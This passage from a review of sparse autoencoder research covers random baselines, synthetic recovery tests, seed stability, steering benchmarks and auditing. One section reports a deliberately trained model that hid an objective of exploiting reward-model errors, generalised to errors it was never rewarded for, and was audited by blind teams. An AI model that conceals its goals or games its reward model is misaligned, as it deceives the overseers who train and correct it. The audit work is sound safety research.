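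The latents did differ in a way that the scores did not capture. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract things. In the randomised models, latents in all layers mostly responded to one token or a few. The researchers therefore do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They also cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

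The autoencoders were trained on only 100 million tokens, far fewer than Anthropic's in 2023, but a smaller set of runs with a billion tokens gave similar results. The study is strong evidence against using an average autointerpretability score to show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned, but much weaker evidence about whether the autoencoder has found it.

### Synthetic data with 32 features per dimension

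Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, returned to the experiment that had encouraged researchers in 2022, the recovery of known features from synthetic data. They made it much harder:

| | December 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 512 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 256 | 100 |
| Features per dimension | 2 | 32 |
| Features active at once, on average | 5 | 20 |

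They gave four modern autoencoder designs the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. In the first version of the test, where all features were equally common, OpenAI's TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the data. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

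In the second version, the most common features were active in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Compressed sensing gives a rough idea of why the 2022 test was easier. For k active features out of h, the number of dimensions needed grows as k log(h/k). This product is about 23 for the 2022 data, which had 256 dimensions, and about 102 for the 2026 data, which had only 100 dimensions. The constant multiplying it is unknown, but the 2026 data had far fewer dimensions relative to the number needed.

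The interference between features shows the same thing. In 2022 it was so weak that inactive features hardly ever looked active, but in 2026 it is about half the strength of a typical feature. When more than 3,000 features are inactive, at least 50 will usually match an input better than a typical active feature should. A single matrix multiplication and a threshold will therefore often select the wrong latents, even if the dictionary is perfect.

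An autoencoder can miss most features and still produce a good copy of its input because some features occur much more often than others. In the second version, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations. The rarer half account for less than 1%, so learning them would improve the copy very little.

Heap and colleagues replicated the 2022 result. They generated data by the original procedure and again found a range of L1 coefficients at which an autoencoder recovers the features almost perfectly. The 2026 test, however, gives reason for caution about extending that result to other data. It supports the early objection that two features per dimension was too few. The outcome also depends on the autoencoder's design, since TopK succeeded on the equally common features where the others failed. Nobody knows which of these data sets is closer to the activations of a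 language model. The features in the 2026 data are independent, unlike those in real text, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery harder still.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

To run tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three restricted autoencoders. The first has a frozen decoder, so its latents' directions are random and never change. The second has a frozen encoder, so random directions determine which texts can activate each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. If the standard tests measured whether an autoencoder has learned a model's features, normal autoencoders should beat all three easily.

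The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and about 74,000 latents. One test measured how well the single best latent could classify texts, for example by topic or sentiment, with 0.5 as chance. Another tested causal editing. Given "Paris is in France", the researchers replaced some of the latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents per token:

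| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Best single latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

On autointerpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the normal one 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

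The classification results are the most damaging. A frozen encoder, whose latents respond to random directions, got more than 60% of the way from chance to the normal autoencoder's score. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by luck, and the test uses the best one. The same concern applies to earlier evidence, including the single-latent test that Gao and colleagues ran on GPT-4.

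Other parts of the result don't fully support the headline claim that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders. The frozen decoder came close on classification and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, but no single baseline matched the trained autoencoders on everything. In 30 comparisons across two models, the normally trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on classification in 21 and on editing in 20. In two of the three layers tested, nearly every autoencoder scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing, so the test could hardly have separated good autoencoders from bad ones there.

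The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training can therefore give each latent a large learned component, and it can also change the encoder freely. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, but this stricter limit still allows a learned component of about 0.31.

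Korznikov and colleagues also did not repeat Anthropic's 2023 test of whether a latent's description predicts its effect on the output, which latents from the shuffled model had failed. An SAE with a frozen decoder should do badly on this test, because there is no reason to expect a random direction to promote tokens that fit the texts activating the latent. The new baselines weaken this kind of evidence less than they weaken average scores on standard benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

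### Two autoencoders, two sets of latents

If a model had one correct list of features and autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same data should learn the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

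In autoencoders with about 33,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared between training runs. In autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions, so a single training run misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

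Agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of small L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. This helps explain why the seed problem attracted little attention in 2023, when researchers mostly trained small dictionaries with an L1 penalty. Sam Marks remarked at the time that dictionaries from different random starts were almost identical, which fits this pattern.

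A low count of shared latents can exaggerate how much two autoencoders disagree. Suppose one covers a three-dimensional region with latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other covers it with latents along (2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3. The best match for each latent has a similarity of 0.67, so none counts as shared, even though both autoencoders have found the same region and divided it along different axes.

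Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. The average was about 75%, but many latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little harm. It damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

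As a group, the unstable latents occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run. That region's effective dimension was about 60% that of the whole space, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and used them to start a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as a normal one. Anyone who plans to rely on a particular latent can check whether it is stable, but this requires training more autoencoders.

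The result is reassuring about the latents that contribute most to GPT-2's computation. It doesn't revive the hope of one complete list of features, because how an autoencoder divides part of the space depends on its random initialization. Stable latents can also be wrong. If merging two features lowers the loss, every run may merge them.

### Searching for concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept the negative results on probing and steering but think people have drawn too broad a conclusion from them. In probing and steering, the researcher first specifies a concept, such as basketball players or flattery, and then detects it or adds it to a model's output. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents after it has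 written the first line of a poem. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, and is unknown only in that nobody could have said beforehand that it was the right one.

For headlines, the method is roughly to train an autoencoder on a language model's representations of the texts, find latents whose activations predict the number of clicks, and have a language model describe those latents in plain words. The descriptions serve as hypotheses. Such work has found one latent for protests and another for economic inequality. In speeches to the US Congress, one latent responds to complaints that Congress has failed to act.

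This use avoids several of the problems above. If a researcher uses a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label new headlines by whether they are about protests and compare the clicks. That test is valid whether or not the latent is one of the model's own features. Dependence on the seed is also less of a problem, since a second autoencoder may supply more hypotheses. The check on new data is essential because, among 10,000 latents with no relation to clicks, about 100 would pass a test at the 1% level by chance.

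The distinction fits the 2025 evidence well. The DeepMind team's latents, for example, did badly as detectors but exposed the question marks in the team's training data. But this doesn't show that latents are the best source of hypotheses. Linear probes had exposed similar flaws, and one could also ask a language model to read popular and unpopular headlines and suggest differences. A fair test would compare latents with these other sources.

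Peng and colleagues also group sparse autoencoders with similar methods. The work on poems and addition used transcoders, which predict a later layer's output instead of reconstructing their own input. That work's success is evidence for sparse dictionaries in general more than for the autoencoders people were training in 2023.

### The auditing game

For AI safety, the most relevant unknown is an objective that a model has and does not reveal. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have one. Developers train chatbots using reward models, which predict what human raters will like and sometimes make errors. The researchers taught the language model about these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it, and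 three found the objective.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders among other tools. This was a better test of the original hope than any probing benchmark, because the auditors had no labelled examples of the hidden objective and so could not simply train a probe for it. But the successful teams also used behavioural attacks on the model and analysed its training data. Searching the training data is a much simpler technique, and a developer can always do it with its own models. The game therefore shows that autoencoders can contribute to a successful audit, but not that the audit would have failed or taken longer without them. Four teams and one model are also too few to measure such a difference.

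Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public copy of the model and its training data in December 2025 so that others can test auditing methods on it. This makes a larger comparison easier, since several teams could look for the objective with and without latents and record how long each search takes. Hidden objectives that leave fewer traces in the training data would make an even better test, because the simpler technique would have less to find.

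### Readable latents and steering

In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues hoped that latents would allow more precise steering. On *AxBench*, the 2025 steering benchmark, prompting the model to include a concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept into incoherent text.

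Wang, Hu and colleagues used the same score in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026) to test whether more interpretable autoencoders are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity, and ranked them by autointerpretability and by steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the two qualities were unrelated. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared among those with more than 500 active latents per token.

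The researchers then amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and kept the latents with the largest effects. Choosing latents this way raised steering scores by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering score and interpretability was close to zero.

The study measures interpretability with an automated score of the kind that random transformers and partly frozen autoencoders also do well on. The weak link between this score and steering may come from a flaw in the score, so the study doesn't show that understanding is no help with control. It does count against using the score to choose an autoencoder for practical work. It also shows that steering results depend heavily on which latents one picks, as several defenders of the method have pointed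 out.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered a model with a single latent related to reasoning. Xie reduced the steering strength from token to token, because constant steering often made the model repeat one word. This method did better on mathematical reasoning than steering with a standard supervised direction, the difference between average activations with and without the desired behaviour. The two methods performed equally well on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions.

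In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal of the *AxBench* result. They report that properly selected and labelled latents perform comparably to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. This improves on the earlier result and suggests that the first comparison used the latents poorly. However, prompting also beat fine-tuning on *AxBench*, so matching LoRA doesn't make latents the best choice for someone who can write a prompt. And if selecting the latents requires labelled examples of the concept, the method loses its main advantage over a supervised direction.

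### Sparse autoencoders in late 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but many now claim less for them. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features "truly used" by the model. The evidence from random seeds supports this recommendation, which is much more modest than the goal of 2022. Current autoencoders cannot support a safety case that depends on having checked every feature.

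The standard of proof for new designs has also risen. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing one train the three frozen versions alongside it on the same data, repeat the runs with several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately. Each of their own training runs took about 12 hours on one graphics card, so most groups that can train an autoencoder can run these comparisons too. A design that clearly beat all three frozen versions would have better evidence than most of those published in 2024.

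When a researcher has labelled examples of a concept, a linear probe still detects it better than a sparse autoencoder's latents do. A prompt is the first thing to try for adding a concept to a model's answers. Latents are most useful when a researcher has a model or a large set of texts but doesn't know what to look for, especially if a trained dictionary with descriptions is already available. Even then, the researcher has to confirm any lead from a latent with fresh examples or by intervening on the model.
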